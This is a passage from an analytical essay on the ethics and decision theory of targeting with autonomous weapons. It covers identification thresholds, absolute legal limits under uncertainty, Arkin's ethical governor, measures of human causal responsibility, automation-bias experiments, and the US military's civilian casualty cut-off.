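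Changing one number at a time can miss combinations that change the ranking. The close attack still comes first if its chance of a hit is 0.74, or if the chance of losing the aircraft is 0.12. If both are true, the close attack scores 4 and the long-range attack comes first. The two would probably get worse together, since a stronger defence makes the pilot less likely both to hit and to return. A computer can vary all the inputs at once, but somebody has to specify which ones change together.

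The size of a mistake also matters. If the true chance of losing the aircraft is 0.14, the close attack scores 0, only 5 points below the long-range attack. If the true chance is 0.30, the close attack scores −80, which is 85 points below the long-range attack.

### How sure to be about the target

These figures all assume that the object on the pilot's screen is a missile battery, but it might be a civilian lorry. As with Santoro's white vans, the pilot should attack only if the probability that the identification is correct is above *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the benefit of a correct attack and *C* is the harm of a wrongful one. If a commander judges the harm to be nine times the benefit, say 900 points against 100, the threshold is 900/1,000, or 0.9.

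Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reach a similar condition from the law of war. Under their condition, an attack is lawful if the value of the intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. They split the probability of achieving the effect into three factors: the chance that the identification is correct, the chance that the weapon destroys the target, and how closely the target's destruction is tied to the effect. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy a military or a civilian object, and destroying the target is certain to achieve the effect, their condition reduces to the formula above.

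The extra factors can raise the threshold. Suppose the target is an insurgent commander whose death has only an even chance of disrupting his group, because a deputy may take over. A correct attack is then worth 50 on average instead of 100, and the threshold rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. The type of building can also matter. If a bomb has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a military bunker but a 90 per cent chance of destroying an ordinary house, the threshold is about 0.94 for an attacker who can't tell which one he is looking at.

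Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, since nobody can measure the value of an effect precisely. They offer it as a way to think about a decision and let commanders decide how much certainty to require.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes mistaking an enemy for a civilian as the most significant threat to a soldier, because the enemy may then attack. The 100 points for destroying the battery already cover that danger. An analyst who also subtracts 100 points for leaving a real battery alone counts the danger twice, which lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.82.

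### What a second look is worth

At a probability of 0.8, attacking scores 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100 and holding fire scores 0, so the pilot should hold fire. Suppose instead that she could find out for certain what the object is before acting. Eight times in ten she would attack correctly and gain 100, and twice in ten she would hold fire and lose nothing. Her average score would be 80, compared with 0 for the best choice she could make without looking. Decision analysts call this gain the value of perfect information. Any harm from the delay would have to be subtracted from it.

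A second look can also be worthwhile when she is already sure enough to attack. At a probability of 0.95, attacking at once scores 50 and acting on certain knowledge scores 95, so the look is worth up to 45. It is worth the most, up to 90, at the threshold of 0.9. So a system that stops gathering evidence as soon as a target passes the threshold stops when more evidence would be most useful.

Real sensors make mistakes, which reduces the value of looking. Suppose a drone reports correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether the object is military or civilian, and the pilot attacks only if the drone reports a battery. From a starting probability of 0.8, the look is worth 67 points. If the drone is right 70 per cent of the time, the look is worth only 2. Information has value in this calculation only if it could change the decision. At 65 per cent accuracy, the look is worth nothing, because even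 a report of a battery would raise the probability only to 0.88 and the pilot would still hold fire.

Even an accurate report won't help if the decision-maker doesn't believe it. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a soldier who has good evidence that someone is a civilian but distrusts the channel it came through, perhaps because he fears the enemy has faked the evidence. A careful soldier may then look for more evidence.

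Delay also carries risks. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the object will leave during the look, the value of certain knowledge falls from 80 to 64. The battery might also shoot down a friendly aircraft in the meantime. That danger is a reason to attack at once if the pilot would attack without the look, but at 0.8 she would hold fire without it, which would also leave the battery standing.

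A fixed building usually allows more time for checks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth's “Warfighter” Ethos* reports that maps clearly labelled the school in Minab and that satellite images showed a children's sports field. If that is right, a second look before the strike might have taken very little time or effort.

### A thousand attacks

In 1,000 attacks, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, about 100 will be wrong. If the system is poorly calibrated and the true probability is 0.8 when it reports 0.9, about 200 will be wrong. With the values used above, the gains and losses cancel out in the first case, and the attacks lose a total of 100,000 points in the second.

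With a threshold of 0.9, the share of attacks that are wrong can be below a tenth, since many targets will be well above the threshold. But a faster system may find many more targets that only just pass, so the total number of wrongful attacks can rise even if the threshold stays the same.

In a large campaign, even a small error rate can lead to many wrong attacks. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026), US forces used more than 10,000 munitions in strikes across Iran. The number of separate attacks was probably lower, because several munitions may hit one target. If there were 4,000 attacks, for illustration, and each target had a 99 per cent chance of being the right one, about 40 attacks would have been aimed at the wrong target.

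A single commander is unlikely to notice that the true probability is 0.8 rather than 0.9. In ten attacks she would expect two mistakes instead of one, but a well-calibrated system would also make two or more mistakes about a quarter of the time. Across 1,000 attacks, the difference between 100 and 200 mistakes would be obvious if somebody pooled the results and found out what each attack had hit.

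The software's mistakes may also be correlated. Different pilots tend to make different mistakes, but if every unit uses the same software, a decoy that fools one unit can fool the others.

### Why a prohibition is not a weight

The identification formula becomes dangerous when a target is very valuable. If a correct attack gains 8,100 points and a wrongful one still loses 900, the threshold is 900/9,000, or 0.1. Attacking would then score higher than holding fire even when the object is almost 90% likely to be civilian.

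The law forbids this. Additional Protocol I requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a building such as a house or school is not in military use. The United States has not ratified that treaty, but since 2023 its law-of-war manual has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Such a duty, like Schmitt and Thurnher's ceiling on civilian harm, has to be a limit that no gain can outweigh. The four steps of DeWees and colleagues have no separate place for such a limit.

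Setting an enormous penalty for a wrongful attack doesn't solve the problem. The table gives the probability of correct identification that each of four rules requires for targets of different value. The limit of 0.8 is only an illustration, because neither the treaty nor the manual gives a number.

| Rule | Target worth 25 | Target worth 100 | Target worth 8,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 900 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
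| Penalty of 900,000 | 0.99997 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| Fixed limit of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Limit of 0.8 and penalty of 900 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The enormous penalty rules out almost every attack on ordinary targets, but a valuable enough target could still outweigh it. The fixed limit alone would allow an attack on a target worth 100 at a probability of 0.85, even though that attack has a negative score. Combining the limit with the smaller penalty avoids these problems. The penalty raises the certainty required for less valuable targets, and the limit keeps it from falling too low for very valuable ones.

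Schmitt and Schauss report that the legal scholar Adil Haque proposed something similar. Under his proposal, an attacker must always have at least a reasonable belief, based on decisive evidence, that the target is lawful. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because Haque thinks killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, would set different standards for different kinds of target, borrowing from American law on police searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough for attacking enemy military equipment, while attacking civilians who are taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of evidence, which lawyers usually understand as more likely than not, a standard well below 0.9.

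Schmitt and Schauss prefer a direct balance between military value and the risk to civilians. They agree that doubt can rule out an attack and that speculation is never enough, but they don't specify a threshold, so their approach has the same difficulty as the first row of the table.

Governments also disagree about how much doubt triggers the duty. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts note that Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt", and that Norway weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. They criticise the new American wording because it isn't restricted to cases of doubt, and fear it will make soldiers hesitate. Earlier versions of the manual rejected the presumption altogether, partly on the grounds that enemies would exploit it by hiding among civilians.

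Their objection is strongest for a soldier under fire, who has no time to rebut a presumption, and much weaker for software whose threshold somebody sets before the mission. But in both cases, Norway's approach turns the limit partly back into a weight, because an important enough target can justify accepting more doubt.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to program such limits is Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. Ronald Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army funded the work. The governor takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out, and checks each proposal in four steps:

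1. The certainty that the target is what it seems must exceed a threshold set before the mission. If it doesn't, the design allows the aircraft to manoeuvre for a better look.
2. The attack must not break any active prohibition. Those from the law of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. Those from the rules of engagement apply to one mission.
3. At least one rule of engagement must require an attack on this kind of target. If none does, the aircraft doesn't fire.
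4. The software searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm. It then checks whether that harm is acceptable for a target of this importance.

For the last check, Arkin and colleagues used a table with invented values. It rates the military necessity of attacking a target from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at 1, a low level at 2, a medium level at 3 and 4, and a high level at 5.

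They tested the design in a simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the law protects cultural sites. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, and it allowed the attack even though the people in the taxi might die.

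The design handles prohibitions better than a utility function does, because in its second step no military gain can offset a breach. It also holds fire unless a rule requires an attack, whereas an expected-utility calculation recommends any attack that scores above zero and above the alternatives.

But in the taxi scenario, the software searched for a better weapon and position, but not for a better time. A person might have waited for the taxi to drive away, or decided not to attack a convoy with a necessity rating of only 2. The table also accepts even high collateral damage at necessity level 5, so anyone who can give a target that rating can remove most of the protection that the last step provides.

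Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes accurate identification, which they believe will eventually be possible. A ban on attacking schools would not have saved the school in Minab if the governor had relied on a database that listed it as a military facility.

Operators can also override the constraints. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a companion report by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, examines the consequences of doing so and describes a "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that the system would send a message to military lawyers to review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use his design.

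Checking such software has a theoretical limit. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, prove that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether a given instruction will ever run. So no general-purpose checker is guaranteed to find all code that would break a rule. Englert and colleagues accept that their main example, in which a robot has to judge whether an engineer's railway software is malicious, is artificial. Their proof doesn't rule out verifying a particular program, which is a good reason to keep a governor small and simple.

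### Absolute limits under uncertainty

The governor's first step uses a probability, so even its strictest prohibitions depend on how much doubt somebody was willing to accept. Philosophers have found that any absolute rule has this problem. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether he means to, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Someone who believes that shooting an innocent person is always wrong must still decide how sure to be that the skier isn't innocent before shooting.

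In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes three ways a rule could treat acts that might break it, and finds a problem with each. The rule could forbid any act with the slightest chance of breaking it, but almost every act has some chance, so an air force could never attack anything. It could apply only when a breach is certain, but then it would almost never apply. Or it could forbid acts whose chance of breaking it exceeds a threshold, but this can allow two acts separately and forbid them together.

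Suppose the rule forbids anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, and each of two attacks has an 8 per cent chance. Each attack alone satisfies the rule. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one kills an innocent person is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, so carrying out both breaks the rule. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials, arguing that any court system that convicts people without complete certainty will almost certainly punish somebody innocent.

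One response is to make the prohibition absolute only for intentional harm. A pilot can't be certain that no civilian will die, but she may be certain that she doesn't intend to kill one. Huemer answers that the problem returns when she deliberately kills a particular person who may be innocent. The driver of a white van is one such person.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that moral constraints protect individual people, so risks to different people shouldn't be added together. Each driver has a right not to be attacked without enough evidence against him. If the evidence against both drivers is strong enough, the second attack doesn't wrong the first driver. This explains why a court may keep holding trials even though it will eventually convict an innocent person.

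Their argument still allows combining repeated risks to one person. If a man drives past the same patrol every day for ten days, with a 2 per cent chance each day that it will mistake him for an enemy and attack, his total risk is about 18 per cent. A governor that checks each encounter separately would not calculate this total.

Another proposal is to ignore very small chances of breaking an absolute duty. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists several philosophers who have suggested this, including Haque. Ignoring these chances makes an absolute rule usable for a single decision, but small risks add up over many decisions. If each of 1,000 attacks carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of killing an innocent person, the chance that at least one attack kills one is about 63 per cent.

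An armed force could therefore set one limit for each attack and another for the campaign. The first would protect each person from an attack on weak evidence, as Aboodi and colleagues want. The second would halt the attacks for a review once the expected number of wrongful attacks reached a set figure. If that figure were 20, attacks at a probability of 0.95 would stop after 400, and attacks at 0.99 after 2,000. If the system reported 0.95 when the true probability was 0.90, about 40 of the 400 attacks before the review would be wrongful.

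## Checking that the human share is real

Halting a campaign for review protects nobody if the reviewing officer approves whatever the software proposes next. Every step that DeWees and colleagues assign to people has the same weakness. An organisation can list a commander as responsible for the values and a pilot as responsible for the attack, even if neither ever changes what happens.

### A measure of influence

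*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers a way to measure how much a person changes an outcome. Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, distinguish role responsibility (the duties a person has to answer for) from causal responsibility (the person's actual contribution to the outcome). Their model covers only causal responsibility.

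The measure uses entropy, which here means how uncertain an action is. If an operator attacks half the objects she sees, the entropy of her action is 1. If she attacks all of them or none, it is 0. Her share of the causal responsibility is

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

where *X* is her action (attack or hold fire), *Y* is the machine's classification of the object, *H(X)* is the entropy of her action, and *H(X | Y)* is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows the classification. This version applies when she has the last word. The general formula replaces her action with the action of the whole system.

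The operator's share is 0 if the classification fully determines her action, and 1 if it doesn't help predict her action. Suppose a machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and she goes against one in ten of its classifications, at the same rate for targets and non-targets. *H(X)* is 1 and *H(X | Y)* is about 0.47, so her share is 47 per cent. If she goes against one in a hundred, her share is 8 per cent.

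Douer and Meyer's main example is an autonomous weapon that searches an area for targets among objects that resemble them. The weapon classifies each object, but an operator with her own source of information can stop any attack or order one the weapon didn't propose. The accuracy of the weapon or the operator depends on sensitivity, which is the gap between the average readings for targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, a weapon or operator with a sensitivity of 1 correctly classifies 69 per cent of both targets and non-targets. A sensitivity of 2.3 raises this to 87 per cent.

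They assume that one object in five is a target. Under their formulas, a weapon with a sensitivity of 2.3 that examines 1,000 objects will propose about 199 attacks, 46 of them on the wrong objects. An operator with a sensitivity of 1 who makes the best possible use of her own information and the weapon's will stop about nine of these attacks and order about three others. Her share is *H(X | Y)* divided by *H(X)*, or 0.081 divided by 0.708, which is about 11 per cent. She makes the final decision on all 1,000 objects, but she changes the result for only about 12 of them and prevents about six of the 46 wrongful attacks.

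In general, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to 0 when it is three times as sensitive. Her share is close to 100 per cent when the machine is less than a third as sensitive as she is. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is 60 to 80 per cent if their sensitivity is low and 40 to 60 per cent if it is high. Douer and Meyer conclude that human causal responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions, and that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and futile.

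They also find that an operator who must approve each attack can have the same share as one who can only stop it. This is true only because the model leaves out time. If something distracts the operator for a minute, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, while one that doesn't will attack.

### What the measure assumes and leaves out

The model assumes stable conditions and a rational operator who knows how accurate the weapon is. It also assumes that her information is unrelated to the machine's, apart from what both reveal about the object. An operator who watches the same video feed as the software has less to add than the model assumes.

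The example treats a wrongful attack as only two-thirds as bad as a missed target, which is surprising for a weapon. The operator should therefore attack whenever the probability of a real target is above 40 per cent. With the values used earlier for the missile battery and the lorry, that threshold was 90 per cent. Douer and Meyer report that the general pattern holds for other values, provided that the operator and the designers share them.

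A high share is not necessarily good, since an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. An operator with a low share can still make important decisions. Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator stops one proposed attack in a thousand because she can see that the building is a school. Her share is less than 1 per cent, because the formula measures how often she changes the result but not how many lives depend on it.

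The operator's share increases when her values differ from those set in the machine. When the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10 per cent if they use similar thresholds, but 40 to 50 per cent if their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. An operator who thinks wrongful attacks are far worse than the machine's settings imply will often overrule it, even though it is better at recognising targets. Frequent overruling can therefore be a sign that somebody has set the wrong values.

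The commander who wrote those values has no share in this model, because her numbers are already part of the machine's output. To measure her influence, a reviewer could rerun recorded cases with different values and count how many recommendations change. In the pilot's example, raising the penalty for a bystander's death from 100 to 250 points does not change the recommendation. A commander may spend hours choosing a value that does not affect most of the attacks made under her authority.

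### Measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was faulty, and a red or green square showed an automatic system's classification. Half of the students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart, which gave them a sensitivity of 1. The others had easier ones and a sensitivity of 2.3. Everyone completed 100 trials with a system of each sensitivity.

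| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Ideal human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The largest error was in the second row. Students with the difficult rectangles should have left nearly everything to the accurate system, but they took almost four times the ideal share because they overrated their ability. The students and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, which is lower than the system would have achieved alone. A weapon whose operator took too large a share of the decision in this way would satisfy a rule about human involvement, but it would kill more of the wrong people.

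The students also rated their own contribution, and their ratings roughly tracked the measured shares. On a seven-point scale, the less accurate students gave themselves 4.3 with the poor system and 2.5 with the accurate one. But a statistical analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on the students' opinion of the system than on their actual influence on the results. A reviewer therefore can't rely on asking operators whether they feel responsible. An operator who thinks highly of the software may feel she contributes little even if she often changes the outcome.

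A second experiment, with 30 students, tested systems whose designers had different values from the user's. One system had a sensitivity of 2.3 but was set to miss so few faulty items that it also flagged 65 per cent of the good ones. The model predicts that such a system raises the ideal human share from 12 to 73 per cent. Across the two experiments, the predictions correlated strongly with both measured and felt responsibility. However, the tasks were short, the rewards were small, and none of the students' decisions involved lethal force.

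### Following advice and rejecting it

The students in the first experiment relied too little on an accurate system. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that the advice is good. Automation bias is the opposite mistake, relying too much on a system. Both have contributed to deaths in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missiles killed three people. Automated identification had failed, and the crews followed a practice of deferring to the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

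Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In some rounds they received no advice. In the others, a team member, described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then offered an identification, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described this team member as extensively tested and trained in some rounds and as still in training in others.

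People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had done well in the practice rounds were generally less willing to change their answers.

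These rates measure willingness to follow advice, not error. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so even the "extensively tested" adviser was right only about half the time. A person who rejected all its advice would have done no worse on average. Still, the pattern is a reason to worry about a short introductory course that makes officers familiar with AI without teaching them where it fails.

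Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed a correct answer to a wrong one 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

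The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had been tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Officers should give more weight to a tested adviser, as the cadets did, if the description of the testing is true.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they can't show this. The public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers earning a small course bonus, not officers in combat, and they made only 20 mistakes of this kind in total.

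The researchers found no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and the public. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures probably exaggerate aversion, because the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, and appear to have included people whose first answer already agreed with it. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of the rounds, there would be 1,560 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 they analysed. The total would have been much smaller if they had included only disagreements.

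### Are people and AI better together?

Whether an approving officer improves decisions depends on how good she is compared with the machine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

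In one of their examples, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, presumably because the people knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. Santoro's case against late override is strongest when the operator is less able to tell this, as seems to have been true of the people reading hotel reviews.

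Later medical studies are consistent with this. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 doctors on managing patients' care. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference sources and took about two minutes longer per case, but they scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported a Swedish breast-screening trial in which software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. Compared with having two radiologists read every scan, this found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings.

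An armed force could similarly send doubtful targets to more people. But the software would then determine which attacks get less human attention, so somebody would also need to check a random sample of the targets it rated as easy. Nobody may ever learn that a strike hit the wrong house, whereas a cancer that one radiologist misses usually shows up later.

This evidence is more relevant to who should estimate probabilities than to who should set values. DeWees and colleagues propose giving people and AI separate parts of a task, but very few of the pooled experiments did this. All the experiments also needed a standard of success, and there is none for judging how much a bystander's life is worth. A commander can make a real contribution to the values without making any decision more accurate.

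### Responsibility for values set in advance

DeWees and colleagues hold that a decision-maker remains responsible as long as the trade-offs can be traced to her. The opposing worry is that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap, in which a machine does serious harm and nobody deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict its behaviour, so they lack the control that blame requires. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007, arguing that it would be wrong to hold the programmer, the commander or the machine itself responsible for an atrocity by a fully autonomous weapon.

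Pre-set values narrow this gap because a commander writes down what a life is worth, rather than leaving the machine to learn it. But the machine still identifies targets and estimates how many people are nearby, and it can get these wrong in ways she couldn't foresee. Suppose she accepts 0.1 expected deaths, the software estimates 0.1, and ten people die because families moved into the building overnight. Tracing the −100 to her shows who chose the trade-off, but the mistake was in the software's estimate.

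Responsibility is harder to judge when the commander's values don't fit the situation. Suppose the enemy begins to hold her captured soldiers beside its missile batteries. Her function counts each of them as a bystander at −100, a value she would never have given them if she had thought of this case. The software works as designed and attacks. She didn't intend this result, but she let a machine apply her values knowing that situations she hadn't considered would arise. Similarly, the law blames a drunk driver for a crash he may have been unable to avoid when it came, because he chose to drink and drive.

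The comparison fits only if the commander had a choice. If headquarters chose the system, required pre-set values and gave her no way to recall the aircraft, she resembles a driver whose employer tampered with the brakes. Douer and Meyer call this a double bind, in which a person has a duty but not the authority to carry it out. They warn that blaming her would expose her to unjustified legal liability and self-reproach. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) likewise warns that a person can become a scapegoat for design faults if she has too little time or information to intervene.

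Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, when there is time to think, while keeping the ability to adjust them at the last minute, when people know more about the situation. DeWees and colleagues provide a method for making decisions in advance, but when a system acts at machine speed, people have no time to adjust them.

They also distinguish machines that carry out a moral decision from machines that make one, and admit that the boundary is unclear. A guided torpedo carries out a decision somebody made when launching it. A naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain type of ship has more room for error, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has even more. An aircraft that applies a utility function is closer to the uncrewed vessel, because the commander has set how to weigh targets against lives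 but hasn't decided to attack a particular battery with particular people beside it.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that the gap matters less than Sparrow thinks, because the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for each death. A society can accept some accidents without blaming anyone, as it does when a well-built bridge fails. Their argument is more convincing for soldiers and civilians whom the weapon makes safer than for people who face new risks and gain nothing.

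DeWees and colleagues are right that a recorded trade-off establishes who has to answer for it, which is useful. But it doesn't establish fault. Whether a commander is to blame also depends on whether she could have foreseen that kind of case and whether she had the means to stop the attack or make the values expire. Other people have to answer for the list of outcomes, the probabilities and the decision to let the system act alone. If only the commander's trade-off is on record, an inquiry will find it easiest to blame her.

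### Judging the decision afterwards

An inquiry into a proportionality decision may consider only what the attacker knew or could have known at the time. People who know that children died find it difficult to keep to that standard. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision worse when the patient died than when the patient lived, an effect they called outcome bias.

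Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested for the same bias in judgments of military decisions. They gave written scenarios to lay people, legal experts and people with field experience, and examined whether knowing the result, especially harm to civilians, changed their verdict, which in general it did. Expertise reduced the bias somewhat, and people who had made operational decisions may have been less prone to it than legal experts. That is a reason to include experienced officers in an inquiry, although they may also be lenient towards colleagues.

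A written trade-off would help investigators separate questions that are usually treated as one. They could ask whether the list omitted an obvious harm, whether the probability was reasonable given the evidence, whether the values were acceptable, and whether the attack followed from them. For example, a commander who estimated the danger carefully but gave bystanders' lives almost no weight made a different mistake from one who valued those lives highly but trusted an outdated map.

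The record would also let some reviewers judge the decision without knowing its outcome. An armed force could give them ten files with the results removed, five from attacks that killed civilians and five from attacks that didn't. If the reviewers criticised the decisions in both groups equally often, the deaths were probably due more to chance than to worse decisions. Including attacks that killed no civilians matters because otherwise a reckless but lucky commander would never face a review.

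Investigators also need to pool results, because a single bad outcome seldom shows that a probability was wrong. If software gives a 2 per cent chance that an attack will kill five bystanders, about four in 200 such attacks should do so. If 15 do, the estimates are too low, even if separate inquiries judged each attack reasonable.

Records can mislead too, because software may have filled in the −100 by default without anyone considering it, and a precise number can make a careless decision look careful. Investigators should therefore find out when the commander entered the value, whether she changed it from the default, and what she could see on her screen at the time. Hindsight also affects how they judge the probabilities, since an overlooked clue seems more obvious once it has turned out to matter.

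### What a reviewer should check

The reviewer should first establish who can change the values and how long a change takes to reach the weapon. The reviewer can test this by announcing, in an exercise, that headquarters has cancelled the raid that made the missile battery valuable. Someone should have the authority to lower the battery's value or recall the aircraft without waiting for the developer. The reviewer should record when the last aircraft receives the new value and what an aircraft does if it is out of contact; holding fire is the safer default.

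The rate at which people alter the system's outputs is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A rate of 2 per cent could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Planting known errors among the proposals shows which is true, as long as operators don't know which ones they are and no real weapon can fire. The test needs many planted errors, because an operator who catches all of 20 might still miss as many as 14 per cent in the long run. Reviewers should also compare the attacks that people stopped with those they allowed, to see whether their interventions improved the outcomes.

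A person can't catch an error if all her information comes from the system that made it. The ICRC recommends designing these systems so that users can check an output against another source. It also warns that software can merge several steps, each of which once involved people, into one recommendation that the user can only accept or reject. A reviewer can ask what the officer knows about the target from sources other than the system. Two sources count as one if both rely on the same database entry, such as the one that reportedly listed the school in Minab as a military site.

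She also needs to be free to use what she knows. If officers must write a report when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, they have a reason to accept. The reviewer should look for people who rejected recommendations, including those who turned out to be wrong, and ask what happened to them afterwards.

The simplest check is how much time reviewers have for each decision. It may also be the most revealing, as the disputed reports of very short target reviews in Gaza suggest. Suppose two officers must approve 120 proposed attacks between them in an eight-hour shift. With no breaks or other work, they have eight minutes for each one. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, they can complete only 64, and somebody has to decide in advance what happens to the other 56.

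## How armed forces already divide the choice, and what the rules require

No armed force has publicly adopted the whole division that DeWees and colleagues propose, but militaries already use or are testing something similar to most of its parts. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a planning system that the Pentagon commissioned from Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril in 2025. It is meant to draft plans and test them in automated wargames, which corresponds to identifying alternatives and their outcomes. Software also helps produce the Pentagon's collateral damage estimates, which supply some of the probabilities. The oldest counterpart concerns values. From 2003 to 2018, American commanders had limits, set before an operation, on how many civilian deaths they could risk in an attack without approval from somebody more senior.

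### The American casualty cut-off

The US military called this number the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. Defense Daily traces it to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house. Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, recalls that the general in charge wanted to fire. Nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards, so a lawyer at the Florida headquarters of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, stopped the general, and Omar drove away.

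Some months later, Central Command held a conference to settle such numbers in advance, with guidance from its commander and the president. The conference set a limit of 30 civilian deaths for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The limit came to depend on the target. Gersten says it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

The figure was also zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, including in the campaign against Islamic State. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a military report on an air strike at Hatra, Iraq. The report wrote the rule as "NCV = 0" and found that the strike had broken it. The rule later became looser, but accounts differ on when. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported a greater tolerance for civilian deaths in April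 2016, while Defense Daily dates the change to the end of that year.

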